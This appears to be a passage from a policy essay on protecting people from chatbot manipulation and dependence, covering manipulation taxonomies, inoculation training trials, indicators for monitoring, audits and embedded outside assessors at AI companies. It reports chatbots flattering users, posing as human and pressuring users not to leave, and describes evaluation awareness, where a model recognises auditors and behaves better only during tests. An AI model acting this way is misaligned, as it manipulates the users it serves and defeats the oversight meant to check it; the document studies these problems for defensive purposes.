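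Training should therefore teach people to spot manipulative design, judge what an AI produces, and know when to work unaided. People can do well with AI and still be bad at the last two, so practice with AI is not enough training on its own. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants took on data science tasks that were new to them. Those with an AI assistant did better at the tasks, but they were worse at answering technical questions about the new skills, worse at identifying the AI's limitations and more confident in its abilities.

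### What there is to spot

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sort the manipulative behaviour of chatbots into six categories.

| Category | What the chatbot does | What a pupil might see |
|---|---|---|
| Brand bias | Favours its maker's products | It ranks its own company's tutor first |
| User retention | Encourages a sense of friendship, often by misrepresenting what it is | It says it looks forward to their evenings |
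| Sycophancy | Bends the truth to confirm what the user believes | It agrees that her teacher marked an essay unfairly, without having seen the essay |
| Anthropomorphism | Presents itself as a person, or as having feelings | It says it remembers being nervous before exams |
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it | It turns her cautious conclusion into a firm one |
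| Harmful generation | Produces dangerous or misleading content on request | It writes her a starvation diet |

They wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke this behaviour, tried them on 14 models and found it in 48 per cent of the conversations. Those models are now at least two years old, and ordinary users don't set out to provoke a chatbot, so the figure doesn't show how often people meet the behaviour today. The categories are still a reasonable syllabus, with two reservations. A chatbot that gives criminal advice to someone who asked for it is dangerous, but it isn't manipulating that person. Nobody can detect sneaking from the tone of a reply, so pupils need to make a habit of comparing the summary with the original.

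In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give a longer list of 11 patterns, which they refined by reviewing 482 reported incidents. The list adds padding (long answers and needless follow-up questions that prolong the conversation), unprompted questions about the user's private life, and posing as a doctor or lawyer. They showed 34 untrained adults pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants tended to notice simulated intimacy and favouritism towards a brand, but missed flattery and padding more often. The group was small, and manipulation is easier to spot beside a neutral reply. Still, the results suggest that a course should spend much more time on flattery, such as "great question", than on chatbots that declare their love.

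For teaching people to recognise manipulation by companion apps, the most useful material is about how the apps respond to goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) sorts the replies that discouraged users from leaving into six tactics. The most common was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The others were sounding hurt, pressing the user with questions, hinting at something the user would miss, ignoring the goodbye, and writing as though physically holding the user back. Among the apps that used these tactics, the rate ranged from 13.5 per cent of farewells on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The often-quoted average of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish, the one app that never used them, and falls to 31 per cent when Flourish is included. The apps used these tactics after only four exchanges, so users can encounter them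 before becoming deeply attached.

In one of their experiments, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They stayed another 16 seconds on average after an ordinary reply, compared with 98 seconds when the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing. The experimenters had told them when to say goodbye, so they had less reason to leave than a child who has school in the morning.

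The researchers also read conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were going, and 43 per cent were polite about it, some reassuring the chatbot. Most clearly knew that they wanted to leave, but they lacked the sense that they could go without answering, as they could with any other software. A class could practise this by closing the app while the chatbot is pleading with them to stay.

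### How inoculation and boosting work

Inoculation is the best-studied way to teach people about manipulation. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A teacher first warns the class that somebody will try to influence them, which gives them a reason to pay attention. She then shows them a weakened example of the technique, often a comic one, such as a chatbot that threatens to wilt like a houseplant if they log off. The class works out how the trick works, which in this case is by making the user feel responsible for a program's feelings. In the active version, pupils also write a manipulative message themselves. They then sort a new set of messages, which must include some honest ones. A few weeks later they get a short repeat, called a booster.

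Researchers disagree about why this works. The classic explanation is that the warning motivates people to defend themselves, while a newer one is that people remember the trick. A teacher would need to keep warning pupils if the first is right, and keep quizzing them if the second is. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that memory was the better predictor of how long the effect lasted, with motivation playing a minor part.

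Boosting is a broader approach that strengthens people's own competence to decide. A law that switches off a companion app's notifications by default steers a teenager without teaching her anything, whereas a boost gives her a rule she can use with any app. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules for chatbots to address "drift", a gradual and often unnoticed change in what a person believes and how carefully she checks it. Drift can happen even if every answer is accurate, because fluent and agreeable answers raise her confidence faster than her knowledge.

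They suggest four moments at which a person can catch herself, each with a simple if–then rule. For the pupil choosing a university course, the rules might work like this:

1. Before she opens the chatbot, she decides whether it is to be a tool, an adviser or a friend. Since the choice has real consequences, she also commits to consulting one independent source.
2. If an answer feels unusually convincing, she asks for the strongest argument against it.
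3. If she notices over several days that she keeps rephrasing the same question, she stops, or asks what she has left out.
4. Before she applies, she makes at least one check in proportion to the stakes, and for a decision this large she waits a few days.

She can also arrange her surroundings so that she needs less willpower, which psychologists call self-nudging. For example, she could give the chatbot a standing instruction to argue the other side.

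Lopez-Lopez and colleagues present these rules as proposals that still need testing. The second looks weakest. It relies on her noticing that she feels too sure just when the chatbot has made her feel sure, and the counterargument then comes from the same chatbot. The first should be easier to keep, because the task itself is a reminder.

### How training can seem to work

Tests of such training have to measure how often people wrongly flag honest messages as well as how often they catch manipulative ones. Suppose a school shows pupils 100 manipulative chatbot messages and 100 honest ones. Before the course, they flag 60 per cent of the manipulative messages and 20 per cent of the honest ones. Afterwards, they flag 80 per cent and 40 per cent. Detection has risen by a third, but the pupils still classify only 70 per cent of all the messages correctly, because they also flag twice as many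 honest ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for problems like this, separates two things that the school has mixed up. Pfander, in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, equates them roughly with discernment and scepticism. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well people tell the two kinds of message apart. Response bias measures how ready they are to flag anything at all. To calculate d′, one converts each rate into a z-score, its position on a normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first:

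- Before the course: z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.10.
- After the course: z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.10.

The pupils have become more suspicious but no better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones. Before the course, they judged 140 of the 200 messages correctly, of which 60 were manipulative and 80 honest. They still judge 140 correctly, but now 80 are manipulative and 60 honest. If the course had raised detection to 80 per cent and left false alarms at 20 per cent, d′ would have risen to about 1.68.

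Outside the classroom, the course might do harm, because most messages are honest. Suppose a pupil receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 are manipulative. Before the course, she would catch 30 of those and wrongly flag 190 honest ones. After it, she would catch 40 and wrongly flag 380, rejecting 190 more honest messages to catch ten more manipulative ones. That could still be worthwhile if those ten would have done her serious harm, as with a fraud or a chatbot that feeds a delusion. But a poster telling everyone to be careful might have produced the same result for much less money.

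The same distinction applies to deciding when to use AI at all. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes research that separates how often people hand tasks to an AI from how well they choose which tasks to hand over. A person can delegate the right share of her work and still do badly because she delegates the wrong tasks. Training that only gets people to use AI less would not help them choose better.

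### What the trials found

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people on how the effects of inoculation fade. In one, some participants read a message about the scientific consensus on climate change to prepare them for a misleading petition. Participants who saw only the petition lowered their estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree that humans cause global warming from 84 to 80 per cent. Those who read the message first raised theirs from 85 to 92 per cent. Another experiment used Bad News, an online game in which players learn six manipulation techniques by spreading comic fake news. The table gives the benefit over a control group, in standard deviations.

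| Training | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

The message lost about half its effect in eight days. The booster seems to have restored some of it, but the difference between one dose and two could be due to chance. The game initially worked just as well, but its effect faded faster, which is a drawback because schools like to buy games. In the remaining three experiments, a short video about emotionally manipulative language could stay effective for a month.

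Effects are smaller outside the laboratory. In a trial reported in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran such videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked viewers a single test question within a day. The videos improved recognition of the techniques by about 5 per cent on average. The gain was modest, but a view cost as little as five cents.

These experiments could have the same flaw as the school's test. An early reanalysis of eight studies concluded that inoculation games did, because players had become more likely to call any news false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot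 misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier work. The later analysis deserves more weight because it covers four times as many studies.

People who can spot a manipulation technique may still struggle to judge whether a claim is true. In 2024, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested inoculation against emotional manipulation in five studies with 7,286 people. Participants got better at identifying the manipulation, but they got no better at telling true from false unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. This makes sense because a true headline can be written to make people angry, just as a chatbot can flatter a pupil and be right about her algebra.

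All of this research concerns news and propaganda. Manipulation by a chatbot is harder to recognise because it comes in the middle of an otherwise helpful conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first controlled trial of defences against manipulation in live chatbot conversations. They had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that used a manipulative tactic at ten fixed points. One group got no help. A second read a briefing on five of DarkBench's categories beforehand, and a third read it and also wrote a manipulative message, as in active inoculation. The other two groups had no briefing, but a cartoon dog barked during the chat when it detected a tactic. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before going on.

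The briefings didn't clearly work. People who had read one flagged 10 or 11 per cent of the manipulative messages, compared with 4 per cent in the group without help, but the difference could be due to chance. Four-fifths of all participants flagged nothing. People without help followed the chatbot's steering 72 per cent of the time and the briefed groups about 60 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant either. Only the dismissible warning had a clear effect, cutting the rate to 54 per cent. Half the people without help chose a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the one next to it, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the dismissible warning. Requiring people to type a reply seemed, if anything, to weaken the warning.

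The trial had only 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect, and a briefing may well help a little. The evidence that the warning worked is also weaker than it looks. The dog also barked at about four of the 18 ordinary replies, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues report how often people followed the manipulative suggestions but not how often they followed the honest ones. The dog may therefore have taught people to distrust everything the chatbot proposed. Even if it didn't, it is a device rather than a skill, and nobody has tested what its users do after it is taken away.

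Noticing manipulation may not be enough to resist it. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other tactic, yet they followed 73 per cent of the suggestions that accompanied those claims. In an earlier shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people who correctly noticed that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it was promoting. Courses should therefore have people practise what to do once they notice manipulation, such as opening the hotel's ratings in another window.

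General lessons about AI have done no better at reducing reliance on wrong answers. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They accepted 52 per cent of the wrong suggestions, and the text didn't significantly reduce this rate, but it did make them ignore more of the correct ones. This is a worse result than in the example of the school's imaginary course, where students at least caught more of the bad messages.

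People can still be misled after a longer course. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for those whose suggestions had no planted errors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped. In a 2026 study by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, people who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own AI-assisted performance less accurately. The study doesn't show that the knowledge caused this, but it gives some reason to doubt courses that mainly explain how the technology works.

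### Practising without AI

The trials provide little evidence on the third aim, knowing when to work unaided, although it bears most directly on lost skills. Aviation has more experience with the problem. In 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that autopilots were eroding their skills. A year later, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map and recognising a failed instrument.

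If that pattern holds elsewhere, practice without AI should concentrate on judgement. A programmer might find a bug by herself once a week and leave the typing to the AI assistant. For doctors, practising this way could harm patients, because a colonoscopy without AI may miss a growth that the AI would have found. A hospital could have its doctors practise on recorded examinations instead. Nobody seems to have established how much practice is enough, and the evidence that experts lose skills by using AI is still weak, so an hour a month is a more sensible start than a day a week.

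The rule is simpler for people who are still learning. They should attempt a task before asking AI for help, since the experiments on learning found harm mainly among those who asked for answers. This is easy to teach but hard to follow when doing homework late at night. In a survey of more than 300 office workers that Chalkidis and Søgaard summarise, the main reason people gave for thinking critically about AI output was fear of what would happen if it was wrong. A pupil doing unsupervised homework has little to fear, but she has a reason to practise if she knows she will have to write an essay in class later that week.

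### Xie and Cullen's proposal

Xie and Cullen would make all of this part of schooling, professional training and adult education, so that everyone develops the capacity to oversee AI. They argue that the EU's AI Act and similar rules call for human oversight but assume that people can already provide it. The usual examples of overseers are professionals, such as a doctor who approves a diagnosis, whereas most people encounter AI in feeds and chatbots that nobody supervises.

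Xie and Cullen call the underlying capacity "well-being efficacy", meaning the ability to keep one's agency, coherence and ethical clarity in complex and changing circumstances. It includes watching one's own thinking, assessing sources and considering long-term consequences. They distinguish it from AI literacy, which they think mostly teaches people to operate the systems they are given. Their most original point is that oversight also applies to the user. People bring their own fears and desires to a chatbot, so overseeing it well sometimes means restraining one's own requests. They would like a pupil who wants a finished essay to be able to hold back without needing a two-hint rule to restrain her.

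Nobody has tested the proposal. Xie and Cullen describe their paper as conceptual and acknowledge that it draws mainly on Western ideas of individual autonomy. The tools for measuring well-being efficacy are still in development. The literacy trials are a reason for caution, since they tested much narrower skills and mostly failed to improve them. The proposal would be easier to test if it began with a few specific habits, such as comparing a summary with the original, because a teacher can observe these much more easily than whether a pupil has become more coherent.

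### Where people would learn

Schools reach nearly everyone at the age when people form habits, and they can repeat a lesson before students forget it. In May 2025, the OECD and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. It lists 22 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. One competence is judging whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI produces, and another is deciding whether a task calls for AI, so the framework explicitly covers two of the three aims. The OECD also plans to assess media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international tests of 15-year-olds. Education ministries tend to teach what PISA measures, so including honest messages in the test as well as manipulative ones could keep them from teaching students to distrust everything.

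Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It did not prescribe a particular course or a test. In November 2025, as part of the package that became the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. Even the original wording would not have helped the public much, because it covered people who operate AI for a company and not the company's customers.

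Compulsory workplace training also has a poor record against phishing. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees fell for them only 1.7 per cent less often than untrained ones. Many people closed the training page almost at once. A firm that wants its staff to catch an AI's mistakes might do better to plant a few errors in their work and promptly tell them which ones they missed.

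Libraries can reach people who are neither at school nor at work, including pensioners. Pensioners are unlikely to attend a course on "AI literacy", but they may well ask a librarian why a chatbot keeps offering to continue. The librarian can sit down with them and change the settings, though this is slow and few libraries have the staff for it.

Public campaigns can reach millions of people at a price governments can afford. According to Maertens and colleagues, inoculation videos in Germany received more than 42 million views. At five cents a view, showing one video to ten million people would cost $500,000, and a monthly booster would cost $6 million a year. But a thirty-second advertisement can teach at most one trick, and people who see it may not learn it. Campaigns therefore suit a single concrete message, such as that people don't have to say goodbye to a chatbot.

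### Does training let companies off?

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in 2022 that remedies aimed at individuals can draw support away from changes to the system. Both had worked on such remedies for years and had come to think the results were mostly small. They also noticed that companies liked these remedies. The oil company BP, for example, helped to popularise the personal carbon footprint, which encouraged people to think of climate change as a matter of their own habits. A chatbot company would similarly prefer a school course on resisting flattery to a law against chatbots manipulating users who say goodbye.

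They had some experimental evidence. In 2019 David Hagmann, Loewenstein and a colleague found that people who heard about a painless scheme to switch households to green energy became less willing to support a carbon tax. The scheme seems to have given them false hope of a cheap solution to climate change.

This is a serious objection to Xie and Cullen, who say that investing in education reduces dependence on external auditing. A government looking for savings could easily take that claim as a reason to cut the auditors. The objection is also some reason to look at who pays for training. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, took part in the research by Maertens and colleagues, and Google owns YouTube and sells a chatbot. That does not make the results wrong, and several are unfavourable to inoculation, but it would be unwise to let the industry decide what the training teaches.

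Hagmann's experiments also suggest a remedy. Support for the tax recovered when the researchers told people how little the green-energy scheme would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. A ministry could easily do the first by publishing how large a course's effects are and how long they last. Parents who learn that a popular game's effect disappears within about a week are unlikely to think the game makes regulation unnecessary.

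Training can do some things that rules can't. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues point out that AI development is too fragmented for regulators to rely on controlling a few large providers, since anyone can download an open model and run it without safeguards. Rules for companies also can't teach pupils to write. Chalkidis and Søgaard want both information campaigns and regulation. Where a rule can remove a trick, such as manipulative farewells, that is better than training the public to resist it.

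### Influence that people can't notice

Like Riva, Gutoreva and colleagues argue that AI selects and frames what people see before they start to think. They draw on a theory called System 0, which places this filtering ahead of both fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Training improves deliberate thinking, so it may come too late to counter the filtering. For example, a pupil can critically examine the three university courses that a chatbot suggests and never learn of a fourth that would have suited her better.

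They conclude that conventional oversight can't reach this level, and that designers should treat the person and the AI as a single system and build safeguards into it. The AI should show where its claims come from, admit uncertainty, make sources easy to compare and prompt users to check when the stakes are high.

Gutoreva and colleagues say that the theory still needs direct empirical validation. Attention can also probably be trained, at least partly. Doctors learn to look at the corners of an X-ray, and drivers learn to check their blind spot. They learn to look in a certain place whether or not anything seems wrong, so they don't have to notice an influence as it happens.

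The most promising rules for chatbots are of this kind, because they apply before the AI has selected anything. A pupil who writes down five courses from the university's own catalogue before she opens a chatbot has a list the chatbot didn't shape. If a course she liked is missing from its suggestions, she can ask why. This won't protect her from a feed she scrolls through with no question in mind, because she has no task to prepare for and nothing to compare. For feeds, Gutoreva and colleagues are probably right that the design has to change.

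## Measuring the results and correcting course

Suppose an education ministry now has a two-hint rule for the student chatbot, a school course on manipulation and a list of duties for the companies. It doesn't yet know whether any of them works. To close Rahwan's loop, the ministry has to choose indicators, decide which results would make it change the rules, take the measurements, publish them and change the rules if needed. It should complete the first two steps before it sees any data, because officials who have seen a disappointing number can usually find a reason to dismiss it.

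### What to measure

Users may misjudge whether the chatbot is good for them, just as the pupils in the Turkish experiment misjudged how much they had learned. The ministry would do better to track four things, mostly without relying on users' opinions.

| What to track | Possible indicator | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Scores on an essay and a mathematics paper written without devices | A random sample of pupils each year | Scores also change with teaching, illness and the difficulty of the paper |
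| Dependence | Share of users who often stay much longer than they meant to | A short survey, checked against companies' usage records | People misjudge their own use, and heavy use isn't always dependence |
| Distress | Share of accounts to which the chatbot offered a crisis line | Company records, compared with figures from clinics and helplines | Better detection looks like more distress |
| Exposure to manipulation | Share of goodbyes after which the chatbot discourages the user from leaving | Outside testers and a random sample of real conversations | It doesn't show how the replies affect people |

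The distress figure is the easiest to misread. If a company's software used to detect 40 per cent of conversations about self-harm and a new version detects 80 per cent, the figure doubles even if users are no more distressed than before. A company could also make its figure look better by detecting fewer of these conversations. A regulator can check for both by having the company run the old and new versions on the same month's conversations.

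Unaided skill is the most trustworthy of the four measures, because pupils are tested on paper in an exam hall, where a chatbot can't help them. But scores might fall for unrelated reasons, such as a flu epidemic, so the ministry also needs a comparison group. It could choose half the schools by lot and introduce the two-hint rule there a year before the others.

### How many people to test

Averages can hide serious harm to a minority, which affects how large a study has to be. Suppose a chatbot lowers the skill of 5 per cent of its users by one standard deviation and does not affect the rest. The average then falls by only 0.05 standard deviations.

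To detect a fall of d standard deviations, researchers need about 15.7/d² people in each of two groups, one with the chatbot and one without. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the study's power). When d is 0.05, each group needs about 6,300 people.

Suppose researchers can identify the 10% of users most at risk, perhaps pupils who are struggling in class and have the chatbot write most of their homework.

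| Who the researchers test | Share harmed | Fall in the average | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 5 per cent | 0.05 | About 6,300 |
| A high-risk tenth that includes half of the harmed users | 25 per cent | 0.25 | About 250 |
| A high-risk tenth that includes all of the harmed users | 50 per cent | 0.5 | About 63 |

If only a tenth of the people in a study are harmed, the average effect is a tenth as large as it would be among the harmed users alone, and detecting it takes a hundred times as many people. Finding high-risk pupils takes some work, but in the best case researchers could fill both groups by screening about 1,260 pupils with a short questionnaire instead of examining 12,600.

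The advantage is even greater if the ministry assigns whole schools to the rule. Pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores, so each extra pupil from a school adds less information. Suppose each school has 100 pupils of the right age and a tenth of the variation in scores is between schools. The ministry would need nearly 700 schools in each group if it tested everyone, but about 12 if it tested only the ten highest-risk pupils in each school.

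Researchers can also test the same people before and after. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first score reduces the required sample from 6,300 to about 2,300. But researchers then have to keep a record that links each person's results.

If the ministry tests only high-risk users, it may choose the wrong ones, since, as CFG points out, a personal crisis can make almost anyone vulnerable. Testing a smaller random sample of everyone else would give the ministry some chance of discovering that its high-risk list is wrong.

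### Deciding beforehand what counts as failure

Under one possible threshold, the chatbot would stop writing full essays for under-16s if high-risk pupils in schools with the chatbot scored 0.25 standard deviations below those in schools without it. A public consultation should decide how much lost skill is tolerable, and statisticians should check whether the study could detect that loss, because the threshold is meaningless if it couldn't. A ministry that promised to act on a fall of 0.1 standard deviations but tested only 63 pupils per group would miss such a fall about nine times in ten.

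Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the ministry checks four independent indicators every three months, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, it has a 56 per cent chance of at least one during a year when nothing is wrong. A sensible plan is to respond to the first alarm with a cheap, reversible step and an immediate second measurement, and save expensive changes until the second measurement confirms the first. The ministry should also say what result would make it relax the rule, because otherwise restrictions will only accumulate.

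Published results should include those that led to no action. If the ministry releases only alarming figures, parents will think the chatbot is worse than it is, and if a company releases only reassuring ones, they will think it is better than it is.

### Testing the systems themselves

An exam can show that pupils are getting worse at writing, but not what the chatbot did. A behavioural audit can show how the chatbot behaves, for instance by having testers pose as pupils. Rahwan imagined professional auditors who would send fictional job applications to a hiring algorithm to see whether irrelevant details changed its decisions. Outsiders can often run such an audit without the company's help. Latanya Sweeney, for example, found that searching for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting that the person had an arrest record.

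A serious weakness of audits is that software may detect them and behave differently. Rahwan compared this to the "defeat devices" in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Rahwan feared that a self-driving car's software might similarly detect a simulation, perhaps because it contained far too many ethical dilemmas, and drive differently.

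Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists it as one reason why testing a finished model from outside is not enough. A chatbot may recognise an auditor's fictional pupils because they write in tidy sentences and send forty requests a minute. It could then pass the audit by giving them hints, and still write essays for real pupils.

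Rahwan concluded that auditors must keep watching systems in real use. For the chatbot, they could compare their test results with a random sample of real conversations. If testers got hints 95 per cent of the time and real pupils got them 60 per cent of the time, the audit would be misleading, whatever the reason for the gap. The exam in the hall is a further safeguard because it doesn't involve the chatbot, so the chatbot can't behave better during it.

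Auditors also have to know what to look for, and people affected by a system may know this better than engineers do. The Collective Intelligence Project runs its community-written tests on the Weval platform. Before Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the project worked with local organisations to test models on practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included local context. The project also worked with mental health professionals and the Human Line Project to write a test of how models respond to suicidal thinking, psychotic symptoms and children at risk.

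These tests measure a model's replies, so they share the weaknesses of other audits, and a company can train its model on any test it has seen. The Collective Intelligence Project, which lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its partners, says Weval influenced how companies tuned and released their models in 2025, but it doesn't name a model that changed. Still, teenagers who have used AI companions could probably write a better test of clinging behaviour than a ministry.

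Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. British doctors have reported suspected side effects of drugs through the Yellow Card scheme since 1964, when the government set it up after the thalidomide disaster. A similar scheme for chatbots could take reports from clinicians, teachers and families, but it couldn't show how common a harm is. Forty reports of delusions might represent forty cases or four thousand, and reports would probably jump after a television documentary even if the number of cases hadn't changed.

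Researchers need companies' data to calculate rates. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives vetted researchers a right to request some of it, but CFG describes the implementation as slow and contested. Article 37 requires independent audits, but the auditors examine how a platform assessed its risks and don't measure the risks themselves. A platform could therefore get a good audit for a careful report that addresses the wrong question. CFG wants AI laws to mandate data access from the start, so that researchers don't have to spend another decade suing for it.

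### The assessors inside AI companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work inside the companies. This could solve part of the access problem, but so far the assessors appear to have a different task.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) writes that the six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether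 it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. METR has similar access but less power, because it can only publish its findings, while a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would grant. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that its own access is more restricted than that. Its staff get six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce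 takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests the company refused. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use.

As announced, none of this work measures effects on users. OpenAI describes the remit as model alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals with whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. Transluce comes closest, because it will review OpenAI's internal tests for manipulation, but it will judge how well those tests capture what models do, not whether users have become dependent or lost a skill. METR's remit at Anthropic is broader and covers the company's safety practices, so it could perhaps include effects on users,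 but Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention them.

The companies could extend these arrangements to users fairly easily. The ban on publishing results about internal models would matter little, because the public uses the released ones. Confidentiality of customer data would matter more, though an assessor could publish totals without quoting anyone's conversation. The assessors would also need colleagues with other expertise, since someone who is good at detecting deception in models may know very little about adolescent loneliness.

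### Governance as a thermostat

*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) applies feedback control to the governance of AI. Feedback control means measuring a result, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. The framework has six layers. Designers first turn values into measurable limits, then map who might be harmed, build in safeguards, watch how people use the system and audit it continuously. At the top, a board that answers to affected groups sets the limits and can order changes.

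One of Basir's examples is software that helps an emergency department decide which patients to see first. The autonomy score is one minus the share of decisions that go through without meaningful human review, and it must stay at or above 0.8. If 150 of 1,000 decisions go through unreviewed, the score is 0.85 and nothing happens. If the number rises to 250, the score falls to 0.75, which breaches the limit. The software might then refer more of the uncertain cases to doctors straight away, while the board considers whether to return to an earlier version. Basir wants the smallest response that brings the system back within its limits.

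The framework's standard of "meaningful" review is hard to define, since a doctor who clicks "approve" after two seconds has technically reviewed the case. Its sample scorecard, which requires users' mental effort to stay at or below a baseline, would also work badly for the student chatbot. That limit makes sense in an emergency department, but a pupil who gets a finished essay from the chatbot would meet it by making hardly any effort. The ministry would have to add a measure of pupils' unaided skill.

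Basir showed how to write vague values as limits, with someone responsible for each response. This is useful, but he didn't show that the framework makes any system safer. The cases and most of the numbers are illustrations, nobody has deployed the whole framework, and he leaves working versions and trials to future research.

Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands ran a feedback loop during the pandemic, though it concerned people's well-being in general and not their use of AI. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2023) describes eight surveys between June 2020 and November 2021 at the university, which had 27,270 students and 6,347 staff. After each survey, 20 to 40 people, including students, counsellors, deans and administrators, read several hundred written answers and proposed things the university could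 do. The university paid for ergonomic chairs and desks for people working at home and gave guidance on making official emails sound more human. A programme of "PhD speed dating" put lonely doctoral students in touch with one another.

Delft showed that a large institution can survey people repeatedly, publish the results and act on some of them within months, but not that the actions helped. Students' average life satisfaction fell from 6.4 out of 10 to 5.3 by March 2021 and recovered to 6.1 by November, but lockdowns began and ended during the same period. Van der Maden and colleagues make no causal claim, and nobody evaluated the individual actions statistically.

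Their one controlled experiment tested only the questionnaire. They randomly assigned students to answer either their own questionnaire or one of two established ones. Answers to their questionnaire accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction, compared with 51 and 42 per cent for the other two. Students also found it more worthwhile but more exhausting. Some of its statistical advantage probably comes from its length, because having many more items gives it more chances to fit the data.

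van der Maden and colleagues compare the university to a thermostat that turned its efforts down once well-being was back to normal. Their own figures suggest a problem with this. While life satisfaction recovered, the share of students who felt they belonged at the university fell from 57 per cent in the first survey to 33 per cent in the last, and the share confident of graduating on time fell from 50 to 35. A thermostat connected only to life satisfaction would have switched off too early. The figures are themselves uncertain, because only about one student in eighteen completed the last survey.

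### Is society too slow?

Critics of society-in-the-loop governance can argue that all this takes too long. A company may have replaced its chatbot twice since the last yearly exam, and a law can take years to pass. CFG similarly objects to waiting for population averages to shift, because the platform has changed by then.

Measurement and lawmaking are slow, but companies can change a chatbot quickly when they want to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT far too flattering, then withdrew it within days. Most of the time goes to deciding that something is wrong and agreeing on what to do, and a society can do some of that in advance.

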